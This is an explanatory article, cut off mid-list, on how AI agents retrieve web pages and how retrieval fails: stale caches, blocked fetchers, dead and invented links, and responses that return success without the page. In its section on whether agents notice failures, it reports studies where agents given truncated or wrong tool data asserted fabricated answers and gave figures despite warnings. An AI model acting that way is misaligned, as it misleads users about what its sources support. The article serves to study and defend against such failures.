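# The fragility of web retrieval for AI agents, and its defences

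## What happens when an AI agent fetches a web page?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a search or opening a web page, to finish a task for a user. An answer engine is a narrower product that reads web pages to answer a question and links to them in its answer. Both rely on web retrieval, which means downloading pages from the internet while the user waits. A language model on its own can draw only on its training data, which end at some date. Information about anything that has changed since then, such as a price or a law, has to come from a web page.

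Page requests that came from people's questions to AI assistants grew more than fifteenfold during 2025 on the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), a study of how commercial AI search services treat web pages, cites this figure along with a Pew Research Center finding that Google users who saw an AI summary clicked a link inside it only about 1% of the time. Most readers don't open the page, so they have no easy way to notice if something went wrong between the page and the answer.

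A *fetch* is one attempt by software to download the page at a web address, and a *fetcher* is the program inside an AI service that makes the attempt. To see where a fetch can fail, suppose a user asks an assistant whether an online shop still accepts returns after three weeks, and the shop's returns page is at help.example.com/returns.

### From the question to the server

The fetcher first needs a URL, which can come from search results, the user, a link on a page the agent has already opened, or the model's memory of its training data. OpenAI's web search tool has separate actions for running a search, opening a page and finding text within a page. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, Claude fetches when a request points to a particular page or document, and answers general questions, such as those about good practice in software design, without fetching.

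A language model's memory is the least reliable place to get an address. *HTTP Semantics*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard for the protocol that browsers and web servers use, states that "Anyone can mint a URI, whether or not a server exists" (a URI is, for present purposes, a web address). A language model can also make up an address, such as example.com/returns-policy, because shops often have a page with that name, even if this shop never did. An invented address like this is a *hallucinated URL*, while a *stale URL* is a dead address that once worked. The fetcher may get the same error from both, but the remedies differ because somebody may have archived the page at a stale URL, whereas a hallucinated URL never had a page to archive.

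Anthropic's tool fetches only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as in the user's message or earlier search results. Anthropic says this is for security, because a model that could compose any address might send private data out inside one. As a side effect, the rule stops the model from fetching addresses it has invented, though a user can still paste in a bad link. The tool also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, whereas the IETF recommends that software support at least 8,000 bytes, so a valid address can fail before any request goes out.

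Sometimes the service sends no request because it already holds a copy of the page in a *cache*, a store of earlier responses. Google Cloud's *URL context* documents a similar tool, which looks for the page in Google's web index first and fetches the live page only if the index lacks it. Google warns that some of the information may therefore be stale, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own cache. If the shop cut its returns period from thirty days to fourteen yesterday, an assistant using last week's copy will still answer thirty days and cite the correct page as its source.

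*The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information*, from the Japanese IT company Classmethod, describes what seems to be a similar case. Claude told the writer that a limit in Slack, the workplace chat service, was 101 rows and 10,000 characters, and gave the same figures when the writer switched models and asked again. ChatGPT gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters, which matched Slack's documentation. The links in Claude's answer appeared to lead to the correct page, and the writer concluded that an old stored copy was the most likely cause. This is one anecdote, and the writer inferred the cause, but it fits what Anthropic documents about the tool.

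If there is no stored copy, the fetcher has to find the server. In the shop's address, example.com is the *domain*, the name that the shop has registered, and help.example.com is a *subdomain*, which the domain's owner can create at will. Computers connect using numeric addresses, so the fetcher looks up the name's address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. If the directory has no entry, the fetch fails. It is worse if the shop's registration has lapsed and somebody else has bought the domain, because the lookup then succeeds and the fetcher reaches a stranger's server.

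The request carries a *user-agent header*, a line of text that identifies the program making the request. OpenAI's fetcher includes the name ChatGPT-User in this line, and Anthropic's includes Claude-User. Any program can copy the line, so it doesn't prove who sent the request. Both companies therefore publish the IP addresses their fetchers connect from, which gives sites a more reliable way to check.

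The site may have a file named *robots.txt*, which states which automated visitors may read which pages. Under the standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, the file consists of groups of rules, each for one or more robots. A robot uses the group with its own name, or the group marked with an asterisk if there is none. If two rules match the same page, the more specific one applies. The standard states that "These rules are not a form of access authorization", and a robot that ignores the file can still download the page. The rules also apply to only one host, so a shop that disallows a robot at example.com needs a separate file to do the same at help.example.com.

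Enforcement happens elsewhere, often in a *content delivery network* (CDN), a network of machines between visitors and a website's own server that stores copies of pages close to readers and filters traffic. To the fetcher, the CDN looks like the website. It can return a stored copy, pass the request on or refuse it. It can also return a *challenge page*, which replaces the content and tests whether the visitor is human, for example with a puzzle or a script that only a normal browser will run. OpenAI advises advertisers whose pages its crawlers cannot read to check robots.txt first and then any protection from companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai. A shop may allow a robot in robots.txt while its CDN blocks the same robot.

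### From the reply to the citation

If the server responds, its response has two main parts: a *status code*, a three-digit number for the result of the request, and a body, which normally holds the page. The first digit of the code gives the class of result: 2 means success, 3 means the visitor should look elsewhere, 4 means the server reports a fault in the request, and 5 means the server itself has failed. The most common success code is 200.

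A *redirect* is a response whose code starts with 3 and which gives the fetcher another address to try. Code 301 marks a permanent move and 302 a temporary one, and fetchers usually follow both automatically. This is mostly helpful, but the new address may be the shop's homepage, which has nothing about returns, or it may be on a different domain. An agent that checks only the original address will miss the change.

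A failure code doesn't always show why an agent couldn't get a page. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026), a study of what websites return to automated visitors, classifies a page as dead if the server returns 404 (not found) or 410 (gone) or if the name has no DNS record, and as blocked if the server returns 401 (unauthorized), 403 (forbidden) or 429 (too many requests). But the IETF's HTTP standard allows a server to return 404 for a page that exists but that its owner wants to hide, and a 404 doesn't indicate whether the page is missing temporarily or permanently. A page classified as dead may therefore be blocked or only temporarily missing.

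A 200 status also does not establish that the fetcher has the page. Zhang found 200 responses whose bodies held access-denied notices, challenge pages, placeholders on parked domains (registered names with no site) and product listings that contained only the word "Loading". A response with status 200 that lacks the main content of the requested page is a *silent fetch failure*. Similarly, when Anthropic's tool cannot fetch a page, the developer's program still receives a 200 because its request to Anthropic succeeded, and the error is in the response body. A developer who counts only these status codes would record the failed fetch as a success.

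The listing reads only "Loading" because its server, like those of many modern sites, sends a nearly empty page together with scripts, small programs that run in the visitor's browser and bring in the text. A *static fetch* downloads only the page's source and runs nothing. A *rendered fetch* loads the page in a real browser and saves the text after the scripts have run. Zhang fetched 8,800 addresses both ways. The static client sent a single request and followed redirects. The rendered client opened the page in a windowless version of the Chromium browser, waited up to eight seconds for network activity to stop, and saved the visible text. The median static fetch took 1.6 seconds and the median rendered fetch 19.7, which largely explains why a service with a user waiting would prefer static fetches. Anthropic's tool does not support pages that depend on scripts in this way, according to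 its documentation.

Software next turns the body into plain text, because formatting code and menus cost money to process and add little. Language models read text in *tokens*, pieces of a few characters each, and customers pay by the token. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a long research paper about 125,000. Developers can set a limit, and the tool cuts off any text beyond it. If the shop's rule on late returns is at the bottom of a very long page, the model may never receive it.

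Finally, the model reads what is left, writes its answer and adds a citation. The citation links to an address but doesn't record what the fetcher received from it, so a user who clicks on it may see a newer version of the page, or a full page where the fetcher got an empty frame. Anthropic's tool gives developers the time of each retrieval, but whether users see it depends on the product. As Chen and colleagues point out, users who find a mistake in a cited answer cannot tell whether it came from the page, the retrieval or the model.

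### Three kinds of AI traffic

AI companies also run *crawlers*, programs that visit large numbers of pages automatically. Some crawlers collect text for training future models. Others build a search index, the catalogue from which an assistant later picks addresses. Unlike crawlers, the fetcher visits a page because a user has just asked something. The large companies give each of these programs its own name so that websites can treat them differently, and Cloudflare's *Bot reference* sorts them into matching categories.

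| Purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic | Perplexity | Cloudflare's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training models | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | none listed | AI Crawler |
| Building a search index | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | PerplexityBot | AI Search |
| Answering one user's question | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Perplexity-User | AI Assistant |

The effect of a block depends on which of these robots a website excludes. A site that excludes GPTBot asks OpenAI not to train on its pages, which has no effect on today's answers. If it excludes OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI will leave it out of ChatGPT's search answers, though it may still appear as a plain link. According to Anthropic, excluding Claude-User prevents Claude from retrieving a site's pages to answer a user's question. Publishers can easily confuse these robots. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, a guide for website owners,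 says a common mistake is to block only GPTBot and assume that no OpenAI product can then see the site. The guide reports that about 13% of 668,523 websites sampled in September 2026 had rules for specific AI robots, so most had not distinguished between them.

An error does more immediate damage to a fetcher than to a crawler, because a crawler can try again the next day, while a fetcher has a user waiting and perhaps only one chance. Fetchers also meet more resistance. Akamai, which runs a large CDN, reports that its customers' defences block or slow ChatGPT-User far more than OpenAI's training and search crawlers.

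Chen and colleagues explain why the rules of the web fit fetchers poorly. A fetcher requests a page for one person, as a browser does. But the service then rewrites the page for the model, as some intermediary servers do for small screens, and it may keep the copy to answer other people, as a shared cache does. Each of these older roles has its own conventions, and nobody has settled which ones a program that combines all three must follow. OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person initiates the visit, while Anthropic says Claude-User follows them.

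### Reachable, genuine and accurate

A source can have several different problems, which are easy to confuse. A source is *reachable* if a given fetcher can obtain the page's main content at a given moment. It is *genuine* if it comes from the publisher it appears to come from, and *accurate* if its statements are true.

An imitation shop has the first property but can lack the other two. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* includes a warning about domain names that swap in letters from another alphabet, such as amazon.com with a Cyrillic "а" at the front, which looks identical on a screen but is a different domain. If a fraudster registers such a look-alike of the shop's domain, copies the returns page, and changes the returns period and the address for parcels, the DNS lookup still succeeds. The server returns a 200 status and a full page of text, and the model quotes it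 correctly, so the answer is false even though no step in the pipeline has failed.

Encryption does not protect against look-alike domains, although people often take it as a sign of safety. When an address begins with https, the server has to prove that it holds the secret key for a certificate that covers the domain. This stops an outsider from impersonating example.com itself, but a fraudster who controls a look-alike domain can hold a valid certificate for it. The fraudster's response is authoritative in HTTP's terms, because authority means control of the address. The IETF describes phishing as an attack on the user's perception of authority, and recommends that browsers and similar software make it easy for users to inspect an address before they act. When an agent picks the address and acts on the page by itself, the user has no chance to inspect the address first.

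Other combinations of reachable, genuine and accurate are fairly common. A newspaper's page may be genuine and accurate but unreachable because its CDN refuses the fetcher. If the Classmethod writer's diagnosis is right, Claude had a genuine but outdated copy of Slack's page. An imitation site can be accurate as long as its operator doesn't change the copied text.

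## How often do the pages that AI systems cite no longer exist?

Even an AI model that cites only real pages will cite some that have since disappeared, so a dead link in an AI answer isn't always a hallucination. This loss of pages from the addresses where their owners published them, called *link rot*, is much older than AI. It is hard to judge the number of dead links in AI answers without knowing how quickly ordinary pages disappear.

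### Why pages disappear

Most lost pages disappear from websites that still work. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) sampled just under a million pages that had existed at some point between 2013 and 2023. A quarter of them were gone by October 2023. About 16% of the sample were missing from sites that still worked, and the other 9% were on domains that had stopped working.

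The shop at example.com could lose its returns page in either of these ways. A redesign might move the help articles to new addresses, and if nobody sets up redirects, every old link to them breaks. Or the shop might close and stop paying for its domain, and its DNS entry would disappear. Owners can also lose the content itself. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) describes how the Pakistan Embassy International School and College in Tehran moved its website to a new domain and lost the visible contents of its old site.

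Lapsed domains are common in older samples. Garg, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, drew 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. When they checked in June 2023, the DNS lookup failed for 36% of the domains.

Some lost pages redirect to a different page instead of returning an error. One address in Garg and colleagues' sample once led to a job listing on a university's alumni site and now redirects to the university's homepage. Other redirects ended at login pages or online pharmacies, and 489 addresses on 82 domains led to the music video from the "rickrolling" prank. A link checker that follows redirects and checks only the final status code would count these addresses as working.

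*Content drift* is a change in what a page says while its address stays the same. If a shop cuts its returns period from thirty days to fourteen, the link still works, but an older answer that said thirty now cites a page that contradicts it. Software can count broken links from status codes, but to detect drift it needs an older copy of the page to compare with the current one. Pew's study did not include drift.

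Drift may be more common than link rot in academic work. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites research from 2017 on doctoral theses at one large university, in which 23% of web references had rotted and about 50% had drifted. Zhang puts silent drift among sources cited in AI answers at 5.8%. The figures aren't directly comparable, partly because a page can change a lot and still contain the passage that supports a claim.

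### How quickly pages die

Pew found that 38% of the pages in its sample from 2013 were gone a decade later. About one in five pages from 2021 and 8% of pages from 2023 were also gone by then, so much of the loss happens early. Pew counted a page as gone only if it returned one of nine error codes that definitely indicate a missing page or a dead server, so the true losses were probably larger.

Pew also checked the links on existing pages. These links are a closer comparison for AI citations because someone chose to cite each linked page. Pew found that 5% of links on news pages, 6% of links on government pages and 11% of Wikipedia's references were dead.

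Other samples show much higher rates of link rot. Garg and colleagues found that about 65% of their addresses were dead in 2023, as were about 60% of those first archived between 2012 and 2021. They counted any failure, including a timeout, and sampled from an archive, whereas Pew sampled from a general crawl. Garg and colleagues argue that results depend largely on where the sample comes from. That seems to me to explain the gap, and it means no single figure measures the overall rate of link rot.

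Garg and colleagues also found that homepages last much longer than the pages beneath them. Among addresses that had died, the median lifespan was 8.8 years for homepages and 1.3 years for deeper pages. These figures leave out pages that are still alive, so they understate how long pages typically last. AI answers tend to cite deeper pages, such as particular articles and documents, rather than homepages.

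Newer measurements also show fast turnover. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) estimates that about 27% of addresses on German university websites turned over each year. However, the crawls ended in 2021, and an address that a crawler no longer finds may still work. The most direct recent evidence is Zhang's October 2026 test of 4,795 addresses from ExpertQA, a collection of experts' questions with AI answers that first appeared in 2023. Experts had judged that each source at least partly supported a claim, so nearly all of them must once have been real pages. Going by status code alone, 11.8% of the sources were dead. The share was 16.0% when it included pages that were gone but still returned a 200, the code for success.

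### Dead links in AI answers

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to separate links that had died from links that a model had invented. Their method has three steps:

1. Software requests the address, at first asking only for the status code and not the page itself.
2. If the server returns an error or the connection fails, the address is *non-resolving*. A 403 is the exception, because it often means that the site blocks robots.
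3. The software looks up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine. If there is a snapshot from any date, the address is stale. If there is none, it is hallucinated.

Suppose an answer cites example.com/help/returns.html, a page that a shop dropped in a redesign. The server returns a 404, but the Wayback Machine has a copy from 2023, so the software labels the address stale. If another answer cites example.com/returns-policy, an address the model made up, the server also returns a 404. The Wayback Machine has no copy of that page, so the software labels the address hallucinated.

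The researchers applied this method to DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English with answers that another team had collected from 23 systems. They report 53,090 links, but the ten systems they analyse account for only 23,269. The total appears to include links from systems they excluded. Three of the excluded systems had hallucination rates of 100%, which the researchers took as a sign that these systems had not searched the web.

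Across the ten systems, 5% to 18% of links were non-resolving and 3% to 13% were hallucinated by the researchers' definition.

| System | Links | Non-resolving | Labelled hallucinated | Labelled stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini Search Preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
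| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |

The first two are deep research agents, which search and read in many steps before writing a long report. The other eight are search-augmented models, which answer a question after a single round of search. Rao and colleagues pooled the results within each group and found that 10.7% of the deep research agents' links were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% for the search-augmented models. They suggest that errors may compound over many steps, or that an agent may combine patterns from addresses it has seen into a plausible new one.

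The pooled comparison mostly reflects one product, though, because Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the deep research links. OpenAI's agent had a lower hallucination rate than six of the eight search-augmented models, despite citing about 41 links per question. Two agents that differ this much are too few to establish that deep research in general leads to more invented links.

To compare fields, Rao and colleagues put ExpertQA's questions to GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search on, and collected 168,021 links. Overall, 8.2% of the links did not resolve, with rates ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The theology figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.1% to 14.6%. The rate often varied more between models than between fields. In healthcare and medicine, it was 17.4% for Claude, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini.

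Rao and colleagues took these links from the search records that come with each answer, which can include pages that the search tool returned but the answer never cited. The ExpertQA figures therefore reflect how out of date the search results were more than what the models wrote. The researchers don't split each field's dead links into stale and hallucinated ones, so the figures don't show that models invent more sources in theology than in business.

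### Does a missing snapshot mean an invented page?

The label "hallucinated" is reliable only if the Wayback Machine has a copy of nearly every real page, and it doesn't. If a shop put up a page for a one-month sale, an assistant cited it, and the shop deleted it before the archive's crawler visited, the method would label a real page's address hallucinated.

AI systems may often cite pages that no longer exist. For the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), Sawood Alam looked up the addresses from Pew's study in the Wayback Machine. Among general web pages, 27% of the addresses were dead, and the archive had copies of about half of those (13% of the total). Pew had taken the addresses from an earlier crawl, so all of these pages had once existed.

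The share of web pages with an archived copy varies a lot between samples. *How Much of the Web Is Archived?* (Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues, 2012) found at least one archived copy for between 35% and 90% of addresses, depending on where the addresses came from. Alam found archived copies of 96% of the dead links in New York Times articles from 2013, but he collected the links from articles already in the archive, which favours well-archived pages. Pages that AI systems cite are probably more prominent than a random page and so better archived, but these studies did not directly measure how many of those pages are archived.

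Gaps in the archive could account for every link labelled hallucinated for OpenAI Deep Research. Of the agent's links, 6.6% were labelled stale and 3.5% hallucinated. If the archive had copies of about 65% of the dead pages the agent cited, the dead pages it lacked would explain the whole 3.5%, with no invented links. Similar coverage would explain the hallucinated links of the two Claude models. Coverage must have been better than half for OpenAI Deep Research, because at half, another 6.6% of its links would have been real pages mislabelled as hallucinated, which is more than the 3.5% given that label.

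The same explanation doesn't work for Gemini's deep research agent. Archive coverage would have to be as low as 28% to account for all its hallucinated links, and at 50% coverage about 8% of its links would still be unexplained. The explanation also fails for the four GPT models, which together cited around 109 non-resolving links, none with an archived snapshot. If these had been ordinary dead pages, the archive should have had copies of some. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models fabricated every one.

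It is plausible that the AI systems invented these links, but faults in collecting the links could produce the same result. The researchers extracted DRBench links by searching the text of the answers for anything that began like a web address. If the search picked up a stray character at the end, a valid address would become one that neither the server nor the archive recognises. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), a study of 396,188 AI citations, reports that Gemini also sends some links through a redirect service, and that these redirects can expire. An expired redirect would probably have no snapshot even if the page behind it still worked. It isn't clear how many DRBench links had either problem.

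*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows how large such errors can be. It withdrew an earlier finding that 17.0% of references in 50 survey papers about language models matched no identifiable work. The software had damaged many references while extracting them from PDF files, for example by attaching extra text to valid identifiers. When İlter read the references from the papers' source files and checked the doubtful ones by hand, 13 of 9,012 (0.14%) turned out to be fabricated. The correction shows why a failed lookup is weak evidence that something never existed, but it doesn't give a corrected rate for Rao and colleagues, because it covers references in papers rather than links in AI answers.

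Archive coverage of news may also be getting worse. Lozo (2026) cites a Wired report that 241 sites, including 23 news organisations, block the Internet Archive's crawler. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) covers a later count of local news sites. The Internet Archive says publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive. If one of these publishers deletes an article that the archive never saved, a later check will find no trace of it, and the model may be blamed for inventing it.

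Rao and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the archive inflate the hallucinated share, but still call their estimates conservative lower bounds, partly because they left addresses that returned a 403 response out of the non-resolving count. This exclusion lowers the count, but it probably leaves out very few dead pages or hallucinated addresses. When they opened a sample of 383 such addresses in a real browser, 99.7% belonged to pages or sites that were still working.

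The same browser check suggests that the main study overcounted dead links. The study counted connection errors as non-resolving, but about half of the 65 addresses that had failed with a connection error turned out not to be dead. The study can also undercount, because an invented address is counted as live if the site returns a 200 for everything, and as stale if the archive once saved an error page there. Since there are errors in both directions and their sizes haven't been measured, "lower bound" is too strong, and 3% to 13% is better read as the share of links that failed and had no snapshot.

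How 403s are counted matters much more for an agent that needs to read the page. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 9.4% of the ExpertQA links were non-resolving and another 17.0% returned a 403, so a simple automated request failed for about 26%. Architecture had one of the lowest non-resolving rates, at 5.5%, but between 21% and 25% of its links returned a 403.

The study's percentages describe systems from 2024 and 2025. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, and developers may have changed how their systems search and cite, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current assistant invents a link.

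### What to do with a dead link

If a link is stale, the agent can look for the page's new address or an archived copy, and the search company can reduce the problem by refreshing its index more often. The claim that cites the link may still be well founded, because the model could have read the page before it disappeared.

A hallucinated link makes the claim it supports more suspect, since the model may have written the claim without any source. Rao and colleagues propose that systems cite only addresses they have visited. Anthropic has a related but weaker rule. Its tool fetches only addresses already in the conversation, which limits what Claude can open but not what it can write in an answer.

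An agent that treats an invented address as stale wastes a search, but one that treats a real, unarchived page as invented may discard a sound claim or stop looking for a page that has only moved. An agent that finds no archived snapshot would do better to record the address as unconfirmed and search for the page by its title or subject. urlhealth, the checking tool that Rao and colleagues released, labels such addresses "likely hallucinated", which is closer to what a missing snapshot can establish than "hallucinated" would be.

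## Why can a successful response contain no usable page?

The link check that Rao and colleagues used treats an address as live if the server returns a 200, so it counts silent fetch failures as working links. Suppose the shop removes its returns page and the server instead sends a page that reads "Sorry, we couldn't find that article". Unless somebody has configured the server to send a 404 with that page, it may well send a 200, and every program that handles the fetch will record a success.

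In Zhang's count, about a fifth of the pages that returned a 200 to a simple automated request lacked their main content. This is the most detailed evidence of how common the problem is.

### What arrives instead of the page

Zhang had a language model sort 4,560 responses with status 200 into seven types.

| Type | What the response holds | Example | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The main content of the requested page | An article or a product page | 3,575 |
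| Shell | Menus or an empty frame without the content | A product grid that reads only "Loading" | 354 |
| Error or substitute | An error message or a different page | The homepage, sent for an address that doesn't exist | 341 |
| Challenge | A test of whether the visitor is human | An image puzzle | 159 |
| Block | A refusal | A notice that the site doesn't serve the visitor's location | 83 |
| Parked | A placeholder on an unused domain | A hosting company's default page | 27 |
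| Consent wall | Only a cookie or privacy notice | A publisher's privacy gate in front of an article | 21 |

The types depend on what a reader could do with the response, whatever the site's owner intended. A refusal counts as a block whether the site turned the visitor away because of their country or because they are a robot.

An agent should handle each type of unusable page differently. Loading the page in a browser will often fill in a shell, but it can't recover a shop's page once the domain is parked. A challenge often means the owner wants to keep robots out, so retrying a minute later is unlikely to help. Sometimes the site is broken. Google's guidance for website owners lists a lost database connection and a missing script file among the causes of empty pages returned with a 200 status.

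A response with real content can still lack the part that matters. To measure this, Zhang compared each static fetch with a rendered fetch of the same address and calculated the *retention*. This is the average of two shares, the share of the rendered page's sentences that also appear in the static text and the share of its numerical facts that do. If the static version of the shop's page has 12 of the 20 sentences and one of the four numbers, the shares are 60% and 25%, and the retention is 42.5%. Zhang counted a static fetch as unusable if its retention was below 50%.

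Of the 3,307 pages where both fetches returned content, only 2.3% fell below that threshold, keeping less than half of their sentences and numbers. The median page kept 98.5%, but 17.3% of the 3,307 pages lost more than a tenth. The shop's page could keep nine tenths of its text, lose the sentence that gives the returns period, and still count as usable.

### Soft 404s

A *soft 404* is a missing page that the server answers with a 200. The problem is more than twenty years old. Bar-Yossef, Broder and colleagues (2004), in *Sic Transit Gloria Telae*, found that 205 of the 1,244 dead links in their sample, about 16%, led to soft 404s. (Zhang cites 29% for the same study, and it isn't clear why the figures differ.) They also devised a test that later researchers have built on:

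1. Request the address. If the server returns an error, the page is dead.
2. Request a second address in the same folder, with 25 random letters as its name. Such a page almost certainly doesn't exist.
3. If the server returns an error for the random address, it reports missing pages properly, so the original page is alive.
4. If both requests succeed, compare them. The original page is a soft 404 if both requests went through the same number of redirects and ended at the same address or at nearly identical text.

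If help.example.com/returns and a random address in the same folder both bring back the shop's "Welcome to our help centre" page, the returns page is gone. The random address has to be in the same folder because large sites often run different folders on different servers. When Bar-Yossef and colleagues tried a made-up address directly under ibm.com, they got a 404, but a made-up address under ibm.com/us brought back a homepage.

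The test exempts homepages, because a working homepage and a missing page can both redirect to the same place. If somebody buys the shop's lapsed domain and fills its homepage with adverts, the test will classify that homepage as working.

Google's *Farewell to soft 404s* (2008) discouraged the practice because it confuses users and search engines. In *Soft-404 Pages, A Crawling Problem* (2014), Prieto, Álvarez and Cacheda built a system to recognise soft 404s from their text alone. In their own dataset, it found 98% of the soft 404s, and 99.2% of the pages it flagged were soft 404s.

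Not all studies of link rot have used these methods. *Losing My Revolution* (2012), a study of links shared on social media, tested for soft 404s. *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine* counted a 200 response with an empty body as a lost page, but did not test for soft 404s.

Soft 404s are still common. Zhang requested a random address on each of 1,507 sites, and 13.1% of the sites that answered returned a 200 (success) status. This is a share of sites, not of the pages an agent fetches. Only 42 of the 172 responses had redirected to the homepage. The language model that labelled the 172 responses mistook 28 for real content, because a homepage or product listing looks normal to a reader who doesn't know which page the fetcher requested.

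### How often a 200 has no page behind it

Zhang fetched 7,293 real pages and two random addresses on each of the 1,507 sites, for a total of 10,307 fetches over three days in October 2026. The pages came from six groups. The largest was the set of ExpertQA sources from the dead-link test. Three groups came from different levels of Tranco, a ranking of websites by popularity. Another contained links from llms.txt files, in which sites list pages for AI systems to read. The last contained pages from popular sites that can send Markdown, a plain text format that suits language models.

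| Group | Pages | Returned 200 | Unusable share of the 200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links in llms.txt files | 595 | 90.6% | 9.8% |
| 10,000 most popular sites | 631 | 69.4% | 26.3% |
| Popular sites that send Markdown | 186 | 91.4% | 17.1% |
| Sites ranked 10,001 to 100,000 | 622 | 66.1% | 20.9% |
| Sites ranked 100,001 to 1,000,000 | 464 | 71.1% | 16.4% |
| ExpertQA sources | 4,795 | 52.1% | 23.2% |

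Overall, 60.2% of the pages returned a 200, and 20.9% of those were unusable. Out of 100 requests, about 48 returned a usable page, 12 or 13 returned a 200 without one, and the rest failed openly, just over half of them because the site refused the request. Two thirds of the pages were ExpertQA sources, which AI systems cited in 2023, so the overall rate is weighted heavily towards those sources and isn't an estimate for the whole web. The llms.txt links did best partly because Zhang chose only links that had worked before.

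A few publishers can also greatly affect how often this happens. Among the ExpertQA sources, 8.2% of responses with HTTP status 200 were challenges or blocks, and four hosts (Scribd, MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer) accounted for 67% of these. An agent that answers medical questions from journal articles could therefore do much worse than average.

The labels contain errors, so the percentages are less precise than they look. To check the labels, Zhang had Claude review 300 responses without seeing the first model's labels. The responses came from the test split, the roughly one fifth of domains set aside for evaluation. On that split, the first model's labels put the unusable share of pages at 25.5%, and the review lowered it to 20.0%. The first model had found nearly all the unusable pages, but about a quarter of those it labelled unusable were fine. If it overcounted by the same proportion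 everywhere, the overall 20.9% would fall to about 16%. However, the 95% confidence interval for the reviewed figure runs from 13.3% to 27.7%, so the size of the overcount is uncertain.

Zhang then labelled 60 of the reviewed pages by hand, again without seeing the earlier labels. Three were undecidable. For the other 57, Zhang and Claude agreed 82.5% of the time on whether the page was usable. They agreed much less on the type of failure, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The split between usable and unusable is therefore more reliable than the counts for each type of failure.

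Zhang discussed the ten disagreements with Claude and adopted Claude's label in every case. In six of them, Zhang had mistakenly judged the rendered page or the live site instead of the static text. Because Claude took part in the discussion, 82.5% is the better measure of independent agreement.

All the requests came from one location and used an ordinary Chrome browser's user-agent string. A fetcher that uses ChatGPT-User or Claude-User instead may get a different mix of pages, challenges and explicit refusals from the same sites.

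### Do agents notice?

A silent fetch failure does little harm if the model recognises it. Nobody seems to have measured directly whether models recognise such failures on live web pages, but in several controlled experiments with faulty tools, agents often missed the fault.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on tasks with simulated tools, such as a file system and a travel booking service. At one point in each faulty run, the tool returned either an explicit error or a plausible but wrong value. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. Some of the 58.8% may be luck, because the agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable trials where the tool had worked. In a smaller test on two models, an instruction to check every result made no measurable difference.

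Incomplete data seem especially dangerous. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four models with files, databases and a local web server. The agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned a truncated result, compared with 15.3% when the operating system denied access to a file. One agent that received half the rows of a sales table reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

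These two faults differ in other ways, so Kaynar and colleagues also varied only what the tool returned at the same point of failure. The agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data and 16.0% with an explicit denial. Telling the agents never to invent values helped with explicit errors but not with truncated data, presumably because an agent that hasn't noticed missing data has no reason to apply the instruction.

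For web pages, this suggests that the most obvious failures are the least harmful. A page that requires visitors to prove they are human resembles an explicit denial, and a model will probably recognise it. A shop page missing one paragraph, or a general help page in place of the returns policy, is closer to the truncated sales table. This is inferred from two experiments on files and databases, which included none of the strongest current models, so the rates could be quite different for a current assistant on the live web.

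Warning the agent may not be enough either. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that agents warned about a suspect result often mentioned the warning but gave a number anyway. A short prompt allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. If a fetch tool flags a page as probably empty, the agent also needs permission to say that it couldn't find the answer.

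### Detecting a page that isn't there

Software can inspect a response before the model reads it. Zhang compared several detectors that use only the static response, which is all an agent has when it decides what to do next. A good detector has high *recall*, the share of bad responses it flags, and a low *false-alarm rate*, the share of good responses it flags.

The best simple detector flags a response if any of these is true:

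- The visible text is shorter than 930 characters.
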